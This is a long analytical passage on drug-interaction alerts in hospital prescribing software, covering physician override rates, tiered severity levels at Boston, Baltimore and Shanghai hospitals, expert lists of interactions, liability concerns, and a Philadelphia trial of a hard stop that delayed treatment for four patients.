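Other reasons were no better as safety arguments. Respondents said 33 times that they never did anything in response to an alert, and residents gave this reason more often than specialists. The votes had no detectable relation to severity ratings but correlated moderately (0.44) with the number of overrides, so people tended to nominate the alerts they saw most often. That could mean that they recognise useless alerts, or only that familiarity makes an alert seem useless.

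The interviews recorded opinions about safety, and nobody measured what happened to patients after an alert was switched off. But some of the opinions agree with the simulation, in which all 18 residents responded correctly to the alert for insulin with a beta-blocker. The right response was to override it and keep checking blood sugar, which hospitals do anyway, so this alert seems a fair candidate for removal. Van der Sijs suggested choosing alerts by specialty instead of for the whole hospital, and Dutch intensive care units later took up the idea. For the ACE inhibitor alert, she preferred better software that would warn about the dangerous sequence but not the harmless one.

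### A seriousness level in the text

A hospital that cannot remove most alerts might still help physicians tell which ones are serious. The Rotterdam team added a seriousness level to the top of each interaction alert and compared overrides before and after. Physicians found the information useful, but overriding increased. In a questionnaire, 48% of respondents had not noticed the new line.

The thesis calls the increase unexpected, although the 2006 review had proposed it as a hypothesis to test. One likely explanation is the mix of alerts. In the hospital's log, 77% of overridden interaction alerts were rated low or medium, so physicians who saw accurate labels would mostly have learned that the interaction was not very serious. Some of them probably took that as permission to override the alert.

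More overrides are not necessarily worse. If physicians dismissed more of the trivial alerts and read the rest more carefully, the label worked as intended. The comparison could not show whether this happened, because the software logged overrides but not alerts that led to a cancelled order. The team ran a sensitivity analysis to allow for the missing records. A randomised trial was impossible because the software could not show different text to different physicians.

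Severity ratings also made little difference to the American outpatient clinicians who used PocketScript. Tiering changes both the text of alerts and how physicians have to respond at each level.

### Alerts about timing, and the nurses who corrected them

Some drugs interact only if the patient swallows them together. For example, iron binds ciprofloxacin in the gut, so the patient absorbs less of the antibiotic. Giving the two drugs a few hours apart solves the problem. Nurses give the drugs in a hospital, so the 2006 review suggested sending these alerts to nurses instead of physicians.

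Van der Sijs found several faults in the way the software handled such alerts. The window had buttons to stop the old drug, cancel the new one, or override the alert, but none to change the times. To change them, a physician had to override the alert and then edit the order. The recommended interval was at the bottom of the text, visible only after scrolling down. The text first suggested stopping the iron temporarily, then advised the physician to "tell the patient", although hospital patients do not choose when they take their drugs. In 17% of the cases that the team could check, the alert appeared even though the times were already correct.

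In late 2004, the team gave nurses and physicians on eight internal medicine wards a table of the required intervals, and for 24 days a clinical pharmacologist told them personally about every mistake. A second attempt in 2007 covered all 28 wards, but pharmacy technicians gave the feedback, mostly to nurses, and the newly included wards received no table.

| Wards and period | Ordered at wrong times | Given at wrong times |
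|---|---|---|
| Eight wards, October 2004, before feedback | 98.2% | 56.4% |
| Eight wards, December 2004, during feedback | 79.3% | 36.2% |
| Eight wards, autumn 2006, no feedback since | 86.5% | 38.9% |
| All 28 wards, autumn 2006, before feedback | 83.2% | 46.7% |
| All 28 wards, summer 2007, during feedback | 81.1% | 45.2% |

The first attempt cut the share of drugs given at the wrong times by about a third, and most of the improvement remained two years later. Physicians' ordering hardly changed, and they still ordered the wrong times in about eight cases out of ten. Nurses were correcting the times on the paper charts, and on many wards the table was still hanging in the medication room. The second attempt had no measurable effect.

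The first attempt had a table, a clinical pharmacologist and wards with a strong interest in drugs. Most wards in the second attempt lacked at least the table and the pharmacologist, so the study cannot separate the effects of these three factors. It also had no comparison wards running at the same time, and many patients in the last period had gone home before the technicians could check their charts. The table is still the most plausible explanation, because nurses could use it while writing down the times.

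The obvious next step was to give nurses formal responsibility for the work they were already doing, but head nurses and the physicians in charge of the wards refused, saying that physicians should prescribe correctly in the first place. Nobody asked them for further reasons. Van der Sijs suspects that the alerts, at about six a day across 28 wards, were too rare for anyone to want a formal transfer of responsibility. Physicians therefore remained responsible for a task they usually did badly, and nurses kept doing it without the authority.

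Feedback from a person did work locally. When the pharmacy asked for a change, the times were corrected on the patient's chart in 86% of cases, but in the physician's order in only 10%. Physicians who never see the correction have no reason to order differently next time. Feedback from pharmacists also worked well at the teaching hospital where prescribers accepted most of their recommendations.

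### The change that halved the heart-rhythm alerts

All 24 people in the suppression study wanted to keep the alert about combining drugs that lengthen the heart's QT interval, but physicians overrode it 154 times in a month. Overriding is reasonable if the physician then records an electrocardiogram to check whether the interval has become dangerously long. Van der Sijs found that 56 (33%) of the 168 patients whose physicians overrode the alert between February and July 2006 had an electrocardiogram within a month, and some of those may have had it for other reasons. On the cardiology wards, the figure was 45%.

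The alert text gave physicians little help. The visible part described arrhythmias that "may" and "possibly" occur. The advice to record an electrocardiogram was further down, and physicians could not order one through the software.

Forty-nine of the patients had electrocardiograms on record from before and after the override. Their QT interval, corrected for heart rate, had lengthened by an average of 31 milliseconds, while in comparable patients taking only one QT-prolonging drug it had shortened by 4. Fifteen of the 49 (31%) had an interval above 500 milliseconds or a rise of more than 60, the usual thresholds for danger.

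Pharmacists elsewhere in the Netherlands had complained that the alert appeared too often. In May 2007 the editors of the G-standard cut the list of drugs that trigger it from 30 to 20, keeping mainly those proven to cause the fatal rhythm. They relied on expert opinion and the literature and measured no outcomes. The Rotterdam team delayed the change to test it first on the 49 patients for whom they had data.

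The new list would have reduced the alerts from 49 to 23, but it would also have missed 8 of the 15 patients in danger. Positive predictive value, here the share of alerts that concerned a patient in danger, would have gone from 31% to 30%. The new list would have kept 47% of the alerts and 47% of the patients in danger, about the result expected from deleting alerts at random.

The list failed because danger depends on the patient as well as the drugs. Age, sex, heart disease, kidney function and potassium level all affect the QT interval, and all 49 patients had at least one such risk factor. The new list would have missed, for example, a 62-year-old woman with severe kidney failure who took amiodarone and tacrolimus. Her corrected QT interval rose by 201 milliseconds to 592. Tacrolimus was no longer on the list, because alone it carries only a possible risk.

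The sample is small. Patients who have two electrocardiograms also tend to be sicker than others, so the true share of useful alerts is probably below 31%. A long QT interval is also an imperfect sign of danger. Amiodarone often lengthens it but seldom causes the fatal rhythm, and two patients below the danger threshold did develop arrhythmias. Even without the six patients in danger who took amiodarone, the new list would have caught only three of the remaining nine.

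### Rules that use the patient's record

Van der Sijs concluded that hospitals need rules that consider both the drugs and the patient's risk factors, and that researchers must first find out how much each factor contributes. The later Boston study of intensive care gives her conclusion some support. It suggested that a patient's starting QT interval helps show when an alert matters.

Dutch researchers later built such rules. *Development of a computerised alert system, ADEAS* describes a system with 121 rules that combine prescriptions, interaction alerts, laboratory values and facts such as age to find patients at risk of an adverse drug event. Rommers, Teepe-Twiss and Guchelaar (2011) then compared ADEAS with conventional medication surveillance, both on past records and prospectively, in *A computerized adverse drug event alerting system using clinical rules*.

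Chou and colleagues in Arizona found that their decision trees cleared hardly any of the alerts for warfarin with antidepressants, which weakens the hope that such rules will remove most alerts. They also mention a trial of non-interruptive potassium alerts that casts doubt on another Rotterdam suggestion, that some alerts be shown without interrupting the physician.

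## Two teaching hospitals: sorting alerts by severity

The Rotterdam team added a severity line to its alerts, but physicians could still dismiss every alert with the same click. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that ran Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, the severity rating determined what the prescriber had to do.

### What each level required

In 1996 Brigham and Women's began showing interaction alerts to physicians ordering drugs for inpatients. For every alert, the physician either accepted it or typed a reason for overriding it, and no alert could block an order. In 2001 Partners introduced a version with the same knowledge base but three levels of alert. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno 2006) describes the levels and counts a year of alerts at 31 primary care practices that used them.

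| Level | What the prescriber had to do | Example | Alerts in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop one of the two drugs | Sildenafil and a nitrate (for chest pain) | 73 (0.4%) |
| 2 | Stop one of the drugs, or give a reason for keeping both | Warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 3,770 (22.7%) |
| 3 | Nothing; a line of text appeared on the prescribing screen | Warfarin and aspirin | 12,760 (76.9%) |

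Level 1 alerts were hard stops, Level 2 alerts were soft stops, and Level 3 alerts did not interrupt clinicians. The practices' 1,510 clinicians therefore had to answer 3,843 alerts in a year, or about 2.5 each, compared with 11 each if every alert had interrupted them. They accepted 46% of the Level 2 alerts. For warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, they accepted 110 of 260 alerts.

### Two hospitals, one knowledge base

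The practices had no comparison group, so Paterno proposed comparing inpatients at Massachusetts General, which had adopted the levels, with those at Brigham and Women's, which had not. These are presumably the two unnamed hospitals in the study that followed. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) analysed 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005 in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. Both hospitals used the same interaction-checking service. One displayed its 31,876 alerts in tiers, while the other showed all 39,474 of its alerts as interruptions that physicians could override.

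| Alerts that physicians accepted | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate follows from the design of the software. A physician who received one of the most severe alerts could not continue without removing one of the drugs, so every such alert ended in an acceptance, even if the physician disagreed. The 34% rate at the other hospital is more informative. Physicians there could override these alerts, and they kept both drugs about two times in three, even for pairs that the Partners experts thought nobody should ever combine. A hard stop could therefore have changed up to 66 of every 100 such orders. The comparison used only the alert logs, so it is unknown how many of those changes would have helped the patient. Some physicians may have had good reasons to keep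 both drugs, and a later trial in Philadelphia showed that blocking an order can delay treatment a patient needs.

An accepted alert also protects patients less reliably in a clinic than on a ward. Paterno counted an alert as accepted if the clinician removed either drug from the patient's list. For sildenafil with a nitrate, clinicians usually removed the sildenafil, but a patient at home may still have the tablets. Hospital patients mostly take what the nurse brings, so blocking an order there is much more likely to keep the two drugs apart.

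The moderately severe alerts are the best test of tiering, because physicians at both hospitals could override them. Physicians at the hospital with tiers accepted them about three times as often. Hard stops could have raised that hospital's overall acceptance rate only slightly, since the overall rate and the rate for moderate alerts both round to 29%. If the overall rate covers only the alerts that physicians had to answer, hard stops made up at most about 1.4% of them. The overall comparison is also slightly unfair to the hospital without tiers, because its 10% rate includes mild interactions that the other hospital showed as passive text.

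*Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a 2007 conference talk on the same comparison, attributes the higher acceptance of moderate alerts to reduced alert fatigue, because physicians at the hospital with tiers had fewer interruptions. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The two hospitals had different physicians, patients and order-entry systems, and Paterno and colleagues had no figures from before the tiers. If physicians at the first hospital already accepted 25% of moderate alerts when all alerts looked alike, tiering achieved very little. With 71,350 alerts, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but comparing only two hospitals gives little basis for separating the effect of tiers from other differences between them.

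### A hospital that lost its tiers

Brigham and Women's outpatient clinics used the three levels until 31 May 2015, when the hospital replaced its in-house software with Epic, a commercial record system, and its own interaction list with one from the company First Databank. Wright, Aaron and colleagues compared the last six months of the old system with the first six of the new one in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2018).

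| | Old system | Epic |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptive interaction alerts per 100 orders | about 2 | about 11 |
| Medication alerts of all kinds per 100 orders | about 9 | about 36 |
| Interruptive interaction alerts accepted | 30.7% | 6.2% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 8.4% |
| Medium-severity alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |

A system that shows many more trivial alerts will have a lower acceptance rate even if physicians respond to the important ones as before. Multiplying the alert rate by the acceptance rate gives about 0.6 accepted alerts per 100 orders in the old system and 0.7 in the new one. Physicians changed roughly as many orders as before but had to answer more than five times as many alerts.

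They were not changing the same orders, though. Wright and colleagues also compared drug pairs that appeared in both systems. For five of the pairs in the most severe tier, the old system produced 172 alerts in six months and blocked every order. Epic produced 173 alerts for those pairs, and physicians overrode 145 of them, including 50 of the 61 for the antibiotic clarithromycin with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can destroy muscle when its level rises too high. Some of the 145 may be repeat alerts for the same patient. Wright and colleagues did not check what happened to the patients.

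Acceptance also fell for the six most common medium-severity pairs, from 682 of 2,541 alerts (27%) to 463 of 5,685 (8%). The number of alerts for identical pairs more than doubled while prescribing stayed about the same, which Wright and colleagues could not explain. Extra repeats would lower the acceptance rate even if physicians' decisions did not change. But alerts for warfarin with ciprofloxacin fell from 419 to 341, and acceptance still dropped from 31.7% to 17.9%, so for that pair at least, physicians had become less willing to change the order.

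The two systems differed in several ways that could account for this:

- Every Epic alert was interruptive and could be overridden, with only a colour, an icon and a label to mark its severity.
- Alerts appeared when the physician signed the orders, not when selecting the drug, so the physician had already done the work of ordering it.
- Alerts for several drugs could appear together, and one click overrode them all.
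- Giving a reason for an override became optional.

Brigham had chosen some of these settings, but Epic did not then allow hard stops or passive interaction alerts. Wright and colleagues thought the loss of distinct tiers probably mattered most. Their main evidence was the 2009 study, in which Paterno and colleagues compared inpatients at two hospitals. Wright and colleagues described it as showing what happened when tiers were added to the old outpatient system, so it gives much weaker support for their ranking than that description implies. The loss of hard stops can't explain the drop for medium-severity alerts, because the old system had also allowed physicians to override those.

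Brigham then tested how much of the problem was alert fatigue. On 1 March 2016 it hid the least severe tier unless a physician ticked a box to see it. Interruptive interaction alerts fell by half. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle one. Both increases were statistically significant, and removing low-severity alerts from the count can't have produced them, because each compares alerts within one tier. But they were small, and in the middle tier acceptance regained about 2 of the 22 percentage points it had lost.

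One explanation Wright and colleagues offer is that physicians who have lost trust in a system do not regain it just because it interrupts them less. Another is that Epic still showed almost three times as many interruptive interaction alerts as the old system. Medication alerts of all kinds fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders, so most of the interruptions remained.

Physicians may have paid less attention to alerts over time even with the tiered system. Clinicians accepted 46% of Level 2 alerts in 2004–2005, 40% of interruptive alerts in 2009–2011 and 31% in the last months before the switch to Epic. The first two figures come from primary care practices and the third from all of Brigham's outpatient clinics, so part of the decline may reflect different prescribers. The committee in charge of the list had also changed some ratings. For instance, warfarin with ciprofloxacin was at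 Level 3 in Paterno's data but in the second tier by 2015.

### Removing a whole severity level

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, did not display its alerts in tiers. Its software showed interaction, allergy and duplicate-drug alerts in one window, in the same font and colour, when the physician signed the orders. The physician had to open another screen to see which drugs were interacting and how severe the interaction was. In January 2014 the hospital switched off all interaction alerts that First Databank rated "intermediate" and kept the "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) covers the five months before and after the change.

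The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that physicians erased rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Several alerts often appeared in the same window, so the researchers could not tell which one a physician was responding to. They therefore also analysed orders that had triggered only one alert.

| Orders with a single alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
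|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but physicians may not have changed their behaviour. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts, and the number of severe alerts was the same before and after the change, they would have accepted 175 severe alerts in the earlier period. The other 223 acceptances would have come from about 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Switching off the intermediate alerts would then have raised the average from 2.1% to 3.9% without anyone paying closer attention. The hospital's software could not separate the two levels in the earlier data, and the researchers acknowledge that the acceptance rate for severe alerts alone might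 not have changed.

Physicians accepted duplicate-drug alerts exactly as often as before and allergy alerts slightly less often. If alert fatigue had eased, they should have paid more attention to these other alerts in the same window. Halving the interaction alerts at Brigham had at least a small effect on the alerts that remained, but cutting them by three quarters at Bayview had no visible effect on other kinds.

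But physicians would probably have erased about 220 orders in those five months if the hospital had still shown them the intermediate alerts, or one order for every 66 alerts removed. The study did not measure outcomes, so it is unknown how many of those orders harmed a patient. Physicians still overrode 96% of the severe alerts. In the Belgian city of Leuven, physicians overrode 88% of "very severe" alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. A high severity rating evidently has little effect when physicians can dismiss the alert like any other.

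Hospitals can also re-rate individual alerts instead of removing a whole severity level. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert panel at one medical centre that reviewed three months of interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent. This keeps alerts that would be lost by removing a whole level, but someone has to review the evidence on hundreds of drug pairs.

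### Three levels in Shanghai

The largest recent test of tiers is *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers all outpatient and emergency prescriptions from 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's software checked each prescription against rules drawn from package inserts, guidelines and past prescriptions, and flagged 123,914. Tang and colleagues counted a flagged prescription as intercepted if the hospital did not issue it, including when the physician revised it.

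| Level | What the physician had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 (0.99%) |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 (54.2%) |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3,321 (96.91%) |

The 96.91%, like Boston's 100%, results from a rule that forces a revision, although 106 prescriptions got through. Tang and colleagues left the alert level out of their statistical model of what predicts interception because a forced revision is an interception by definition.

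The warning level was a soft stop, even with pharmacist review. If a pharmacist was online, a prescription with a written reason went to them, and the system issued it if they didn't answer within 30 seconds. Pharmacists approved 868 of the 1,089 prescriptions they ruled on (80%), and the Boston reviewers also approved most overrides. If a pharmacist objected, the physician could still insist by writing another reason, which happened in 60 of 220 cases.

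An interception rate of 54% is very high for a soft stop, and one drug accounts for much of it. In April 2024 the pharmacists revised the dose rule for mometasone, a nasal spray, in children aged 3 to 11. The system had been flagging two to four mometasone prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. It flagged 17,729 over the year, and the hospital intercepted 85% of them. Most must have been at the warning level, because the mandatory level had only 3,427 prescriptions. If all the mometasone prescriptions were at the warning level, the interception rate for the other warnings was about 43%.

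That is still higher than the 29% for moderate alerts in Boston, but the Shanghai alerts were mainly about doses, quantities, duplicate drugs and whether the drug suited the diagnosis, rather than interactions. Physicians can fix a wrong dose by typing another number, whereas an interaction alert may require them to give up a drug. The Shanghai hospital intercepted 68% of prescriptions with a flagged dose or frequency and 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not match the diagnosis. It also assigned each rule to a level, so the differences between levels partly reflect the kind of problem and not only what the physician had to do about it.

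The case for tiering depends mostly on the reminder level, because tiering moves most alerts to a passive display. In Shanghai, 99% of the prescriptions with reminders went out unchanged. The content of the reminders may partly explain this, but passive potassium alerts also had almost no effect in the randomised trial. Paterno did not calculate acceptance for the Level 3 alerts in Boston, which made up more than three quarters of the total. Some clinicians may have read the line about aspirin and monitored the patient more closely. Still, hospitals should assume that moving an alert to the passive tier has almost the same effect as switching it off, so it matters who assigns the tiers and on what evidence.

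### How experts choose the pairs

At Partners, a committee assigned each drug pair a level and revisited the ratings, but the reference works still disagreed on some of the pairs that often triggered alerts. The painkiller tramadol and the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine, for example, produced 289 Level 2 alerts in Paterno's year of data. The *Medical Letter*, a drug bulletin, listed no interaction, while Micromedex rated it "major" because both drugs may make seizures more likely. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts, one of the highest rates for any pair, so they may have complied most readily with one of the less certain warnings. Of the clinicians who overrode the alert, 27 chose "will adjust dose as recommended", although the alert included no dose recommendation.

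In 2010 the US government office responsible for health information technology commissioned work on a shared list, so that each hospital would not have to settle such questions alone. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, describe how the team chose its criteria. They searched twenty years of literature and took the results to a panel that included five commercial vendors of knowledge bases, academic hospitals (among them Erasmus in Rotterdam) and the US Food and Drug Administration. The panel settled on five criteria:

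- how severe the harm would be
- how likely it is, given dose, timing and route
- what the clinician would have to do about it
- which characteristics of the patient change the risk
- how good the evidence is

The panelists said that likelihood matters as much as severity but is harder to judge without knowing the patient. One argued that severity should also depend on the alternatives, because a risk is less acceptable when an equally good, safer drug exists. By that standard, the same interaction could deserve a hard stop in one disease and a passive note in another, a difference that a knowledge base rating pairs of drugs cannot represent.

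The resulting list appeared separately in *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai and Bell, 2012). InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* reports that it contains 15 interactions, which the team drew from the Partners list, commercial databases and research papers. Many of the 15 are between whole classes of drugs. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider, 2015) counts 360 pairs of individual drugs on the list, among 86 drugs. That is far fewer than the 1,143 different pairs that three databases flagged for 130 outpatients in the United Arab Emirates.

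A hospital can use a short list of dangerous pairs to decide where a hard stop might be reasonable, but the list does not reduce the number of alerts. To do that, the group needed a second list, of interactions that should not interrupt anyone. Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues (2013), in *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue*, looked for candidates among the alerts that clinicians override most. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive* reports that they examined 4,077 drug pairs, which had produced 158,794 alerts in six months.

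Starting with frequently overridden alerts is efficient, but the Rotterdam alert for ACE inhibitors with diuretics shows the risk if the expert review that follows is lax. An expert panel can reach consensus more easily than the 24 people van der Sijs interviewed individually, because its members discuss each drug pair. Their consensus does not mean that every ward could safely do without the alert.

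Wright and colleagues write that experts agree about the most and least severe interactions but not about the many in between. The comparisons of commercial databases suggest that agreement is limited even near the top of the severity scale, since Micromedex rated far more of the shared anticoagulant pairs as major than Lexicomp did. The labels also differ between systems. First Databank separates "contraindicated" from "severe", but Bayview's software merged the two, removing the distinction a hospital would need to decide which orders to block.

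### Why low-value alerts stay switched on

Reviewing alerts takes staff time that small hospitals may not have. Phansalkar and colleagues note that a hospital may also have to re-check its customised list each time the vendor sends an update. A hospital that keeps the vendor's settings avoids this work, but its physicians see extra alerts.

Fear of lawsuits makes vendors and hospitals more cautious about changing alerts. Kesselheim and colleagues (2011), in *Clinical decision support systems could be modified*, report that designers and vendors sharply limit how much customers can change alerts, because they fear liability if a customer removes a warning that could have prevented an injury. After an injury, a lawyer can point to the deleted warning, but nobody can show that a needless alert made a tired physician miss a different one.

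The excess alerts also create a legal risk, mainly for physicians. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) argue in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that too many warnings may increase a physician's exposure to malpractice claims. One reason is that the alert log records overrides. At Bayview, physicians overrode 4,286 single severe interaction alerts in the five months after the cut. Any one of these overrides could become evidence that a physician ignored a warning, even if the physician had good reason to ignore most such alerts. The vendor can therefore reduce its own risk by increasing the physician's, which helps explain why physicians' complaints have not been enough to change the product.

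Kesselheim and colleagues think vendors overestimate their legal risk. They analyzed product liability law and research on how clinicians use alerts, and concluded that vendors, hospitals and physicians could adopt fewer, better-targeted warnings without a high risk of litigation. This is a legal argument, not a count of court cases, so a cautious company lawyer might not find it reassuring. It is most convincing when a hospital has recorded its evidence for dropping an alert, as the panel that re-rated 99 alerts could do, and least convincing when a hospital drops alerts only because physicians ignore them.

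To reduce the remaining risk, they recommended stronger government regulation of decision support and international guidelines that identify the most important warnings. Kesselheim told HealthExec, in *Q&A: Alert fatigue is one of CDS' shortcomings*, that vendors, healthcare providers and government would have to work together. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, proposed that experts agree on a list of clinically significant interactions and that clinicians who relied on it receive limited protection from liability. Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues suggested a consortium to keep their non-interruptive list up to date and financial incentives for hospitals to adopt it.

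Legal protection tied to a list would address the vendors' fear, because leaving out a pair that is not on the list would no longer look like negligence. But there is a large middle group of interactions whose danger depends on the patient. Leaving these off the list would remove warnings that some patients need, while including them would hardly reduce the number of alerts. Mistakes in a shared list also spread widely. The shortened Dutch QT list, which would have missed 8 of the 15 Rotterdam patients in danger, went to every hospital that used the national database.

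Four years after the high-priority list was published, McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* that alerting in American hospitals was still not standardised. They recommended displays that differ by severity. In 2026 Shareef and colleagues were still calling for a universal severity scale and tiered alerts.

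## Philadelphia: blocking the order until someone calls the pharmacy

At the Boston hospital with hard stops, a physician who received one of the most severe alerts had to give up one of the two drugs, and nobody checked whether any patient had needed both. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, led by the epidemiologist Brian Strom, did check in a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop on orders for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which began in August 2006. The university's ethics board ended the trial six months later because four patients had gone without a drug they needed.

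### How the block worked

According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considers this combination one of the very few interactions that researchers have shown to matter. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept ordering them. Strom also wanted to test an alert in commercial software because, he told HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, most clinical studies of decision support came from organisations that had written software tailored to their own hospitals.

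The alert appeared when a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces the alert's text, in which the combination is "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic before the software would process the warfarin. A clinician who urgently needed to give the antibiotic had to phone the inpatient pharmacy.

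Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, including some with HIV. They used the second option for only seven alerts. The window had no instructions for starting or continuing warfarin in a patient who could not safely stop the antibiotic.

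Strom's team gave each eligible clinician a random number, ranked the list, and assigned the first half to the block. The final analysis covered 1,971 clinicians, 1,872 of them resident physicians and 99 nurse practitioners. Clinicians in the control group did not see the block, but the software recorded which of their orders would have triggered it, and a pharmacist phoned them as before. The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the triggering drug within ten minutes, which they thought was a reasonable time to react.

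| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Orders for either drug | 4,203 | 4,623 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The block cut reordering by about half. Strom and Schinnar write that the intervention group was 88% less likely to reorder, after adjustment, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The odds of reordering were 6.4 to 1 in the control group and about 0.75 to 1 in the intervention group.

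The team randomised almost two thousand clinicians, but the result is based on only the 100 who triggered an alert and on 96 patients. Each patient accounted for three or four alerts on average. Most of the reorders were for warfarin, 78 of 83 in the intervention group and 121 of 128 in the control group. Hospital clinicians often order warfarin one day at a time because the dose depends on the latest clotting test, so orders for a single patient who needed both drugs could have triggered a new alert every day. The team adjusted for the clustering of alerts by clinician.

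### What the ten-minute rule counts

The ten-minute rule probably makes the pharmacists look less effective than they were. A pharmacist had to notice the order, look up the patient and reach the clinician by phone, which could easily take longer than ten minutes. If the clinician then cancelled one of the drugs, the trial would still have recorded an undesired response. Prescribers at the hospital in Leuven accepted 79% of their pharmacists' recommendations, so many of the Philadelphia calls may have worked later in the day. The trial shows that within the first ten minutes a block changes more orders than a phone call does, but the gap could have been much smaller by the end of the day.

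The rule may also have made the block look less effective than it was. A clinician who followed the instructions in the window, stopped the antibiotic and entered the warfarin again had reordered the triggering drug, and some of the 78 warfarin reorders may have been of this kind. The rule also classed reordering as undesired when the clinician lowered the warfarin dose and booked extra clotting tests, although this is a recognised way to manage the combination. Malone, Horn and colleagues, who are specialists in drug interactions, write in their decision table *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim* that closer monitoring and changes to the warfarin dose may be necessary.

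The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alerts were starting to lose their effect. Alert fatigue is an unlikely reason, at least for this alert, because the clinicians who triggered it saw it only about 3.5 times each in six months. They, or colleagues who advised them, may have learned how to get an order through.

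### Four patients who went without treatment

Strom's team checked every month for treatment that the block had delayed. They found four cases:

- a patient who waited three days for the antibiotic
- a critically ill patient whose clinicians failed to prescribe the antibiotic to prevent infection
- a patient who went one day without warfarin
- a patient who went three days without warfarin

The second case is surprising because the alert had an exception for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which may well have been the infection in that case. The two warfarin cases are easier to understand because the window offered no way to keep both drugs when the new order was for warfarin.

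Strom told Reuters Health that clinicians had probably been distracted partway through the order and never phoned the pharmacy (*Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, International Business Times). A resident who is paged between reading the alert and picking up the phone may forget the order. The software would not have processed it, so the pharmacist would have had no reason to ask about it.

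In the control group, the order went through first and the pharmacist phoned afterwards. The patient took both drugs if the pharmacist forgot to call, but went without one of them if a clinician in the intervention group forgot. The choice of design therefore determines which mistake follows a forgotten call, and both mistakes can be serious with this pair of drugs.

The team read the four patients' records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. All four may still have counted as successes in the main result, because the trial would have recorded a desired response when a clinician gave up on the order, forgot about it and did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

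### The ethics board changes its mind

When Strom's team proposed the trial, the ethics board was so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from a control group was ethical. Because the control group would receive the hospital's normal care, the board was in effect saying that "our usual medical care is unethical", Strom told HealthExec. The board eventually approved the trial on condition that the team monitored it monthly. On 13 February 2007, less than a month before the planned end, the board stopped the trial to protect patients in the intervention group.

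David Bates of the Boston group wrote an editorial accompanying the results. International Business Times reports that he was most concerned about the delayed antibiotic, because it is the best single drug for some serious infections. He thought missing it put these patients at greater risk than taking it with warfarin would have.

The hospitals removed the block, and pharmacists went back to phoning clinicians. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, and Strom accepts that the combination is sometimes the right treatment, such as for patients with HIV.

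### Whether the block did more good than harm

The trial cannot show this, because the team did not compare bleeding in the two groups. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that someone would have to review the records of the patients who went on to take both drugs.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. The block reduced reordering by about 44 alerts in every 100. If patients followed the same pattern as alerts, it kept about 23 of the 52 patients in the intervention group from taking the two drugs together. Four patients went without a treatment they needed, or about one for every six combinations prevented. The block was worthwhile if six patients taking both drugs would together have suffered more harm than one patient whose treatment was late or missing. The ratio is worse if some clinicians waited more than ten minutes and then ordered the drug anyway, because the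 block then prevented fewer combinations.
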